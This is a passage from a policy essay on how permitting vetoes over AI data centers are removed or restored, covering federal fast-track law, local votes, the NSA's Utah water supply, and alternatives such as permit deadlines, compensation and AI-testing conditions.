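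Higgs was explaining why government grows, which is a slightly different question from why citizens lose the right to object. He also drew on only a handful of American crises, and some wartime powers did end. For example, the government returned the railways to their owners in 1920. So his argument gives a reason to expect that removed checks won't come back, but doesn't prove it.

Some checks on data centers have come back quickly. Loudoun County allowed data centers by right for years, then started voting on each one. Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania put data centers into a fast-track programme, then restricted them by order in 2026. In each case, a single body or official had removed or weakened the check and could also restore it.

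Restoring what BAAJA removed would be much harder, because it would take the House, 60 senators and the president, and each can block the change. Tsebelis's result that vetoes protect the status quo still applies, but the status quo is now the law without the check. Granholm noted that a bigger Democratic majority could write a stronger bill but would still need Trump's signature. Even a new president in 2029 would inherit permits that are hard to revoke, and a Congress that repealed a fast-track rule could not easily undo a campus already built under it.

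The 2026 elections suggest that voting for federal officials is a poor replacement for local approval, although defenders of federal decisions can say that voters still decide at a higher level. Heath reports that Boulder City rejected data centers by 71% and on the same day comfortably re-elected a mayor who was open to one. It also gave the Republican governor about 67% of the two-party vote. Heatmap found that other communities that fought data centers also mostly voted for the parties they had backed before. People choose a candidate for many reasons, so a general election result doesn't show a town's view on one question, even when that view is clear. A town's residents are also a tiny part of a national electorate.

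Voters can still have some influence through higher levels of government. Nevada elected Aaron Ford governor after he pledged to oppose data centers on public lands, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI data centers are coming for federal land* (2026). He can't overrule the Bureau of Land Management, but he can make state tax breaks and permits harder to get.

### When the government is the builder

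Local vetoes do least against the federal government's own projects. The border wall is the clearest example. In 2005 Congress let the Homeland Security secretary waive any law that would slow the building of border barriers, and limited lawsuits over these waivers to constitutional claims. Secretaries of both parties have used that power, and it is still in force more than twenty years later.

The government still has to ask others for some of what a data center needs, such as water. Around 2013 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, finished a huge data center on a National Guard base near Bluffdale, Utah, and the city agreed to supply its water. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance, the state legislator Marc Roberts proposed a bill that would eventually have cut off that water, but it never passed. A state can usually refuse to help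 run a federal programme, because the Supreme Court has held that the federal government can't order state officials to do its work.

Roberts is a rare example of someone trying to use local control of a resource to limit what a government did with its computers. But every other state would have shared any benefit Utah got from ending surveillance, and Utah would have annoyed an important employer. Roberts also started after the building was built. Water was the only leverage left, because the government didn't need land or a rezoning from anyone in Utah.

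### Substitutes for a veto

A government that wants faster construction can change how people use their power over construction without taking that power away. Four ways of doing this come up most often.

BAAJA generally gives agencies 120 days to decide after finishing a review. A deadline cuts delay without changing who decides, as long as somebody specifies what happens when time runs out. If an office can study ten applications a year and receives forty, a rule that automatically approves late ones would let thirty through unread. If late applications go to a judge or a state board instead, the check remains. Letting applicants pay for extra staff also helps, though the staff should answer to the agency, not the applicant.

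Britain's national route puts much of the decision in one place, and American states could adopt a similar one-stop review. This removes the delay of asking several offices in turn, but it gives whoever runs the single office much more power. A state board whose members serve fixed terms would be harder for a company or a governor to capture than one official whom the governor can fire at any time.

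A milder way to reduce veto points is to hold the vote earlier. In Elk Grove Village, Illinois, the mayor proposed a technology park on land with industrial zoning, power, water and sewers already in place and no homes nearby. Residents can debate once where data centers belong, and after that any company that meets the conditions can build without needing political connections. An executive at the developer NTT told Saxena's panel that this approach suits smaller facilities but does little for campuses needing a gigawatt, which matter most for the concentration of AI power.

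A developer could compensate neighbors for their losses, giving them a right to money but no right to refuse the project. Paying 5,000 households $20,000 each would cost $100 million, about 0.3% of the cost of Abilene. That would fairly settle many complaints about noise and views. But it would also remove the anger that makes politicians pay attention, and the company would have no less power over AI.

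**Conditions about AI.** An approval could require the company to let outside experts test its models, or to reserve some of its computing for universities and small firms. This is the only one of the four that bears directly on who controls AI, and the easiest to get wrong. The condition has to bind the company that uses the computers, which may be a tenant two contracts away from the permit holder. It has to be in the permit from the start, because BAAJA makes federal permits hard to change later. It probably also needs to be in a statute, because a later president could revoke an executive order, as Trump revoked Biden's.

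Someone outside the government also needs to be able to enforce a testing condition. The NAACP could sue xAI over its turbines, against the wishes of both Mississippi and the Justice Department, only because Congress had written a right to sue into the Clean Air Act decades earlier. A testing condition with a similar right would still be enforceable under an administration that liked the company. Without that right, enforcement would depend on officials who may be the company's customers.
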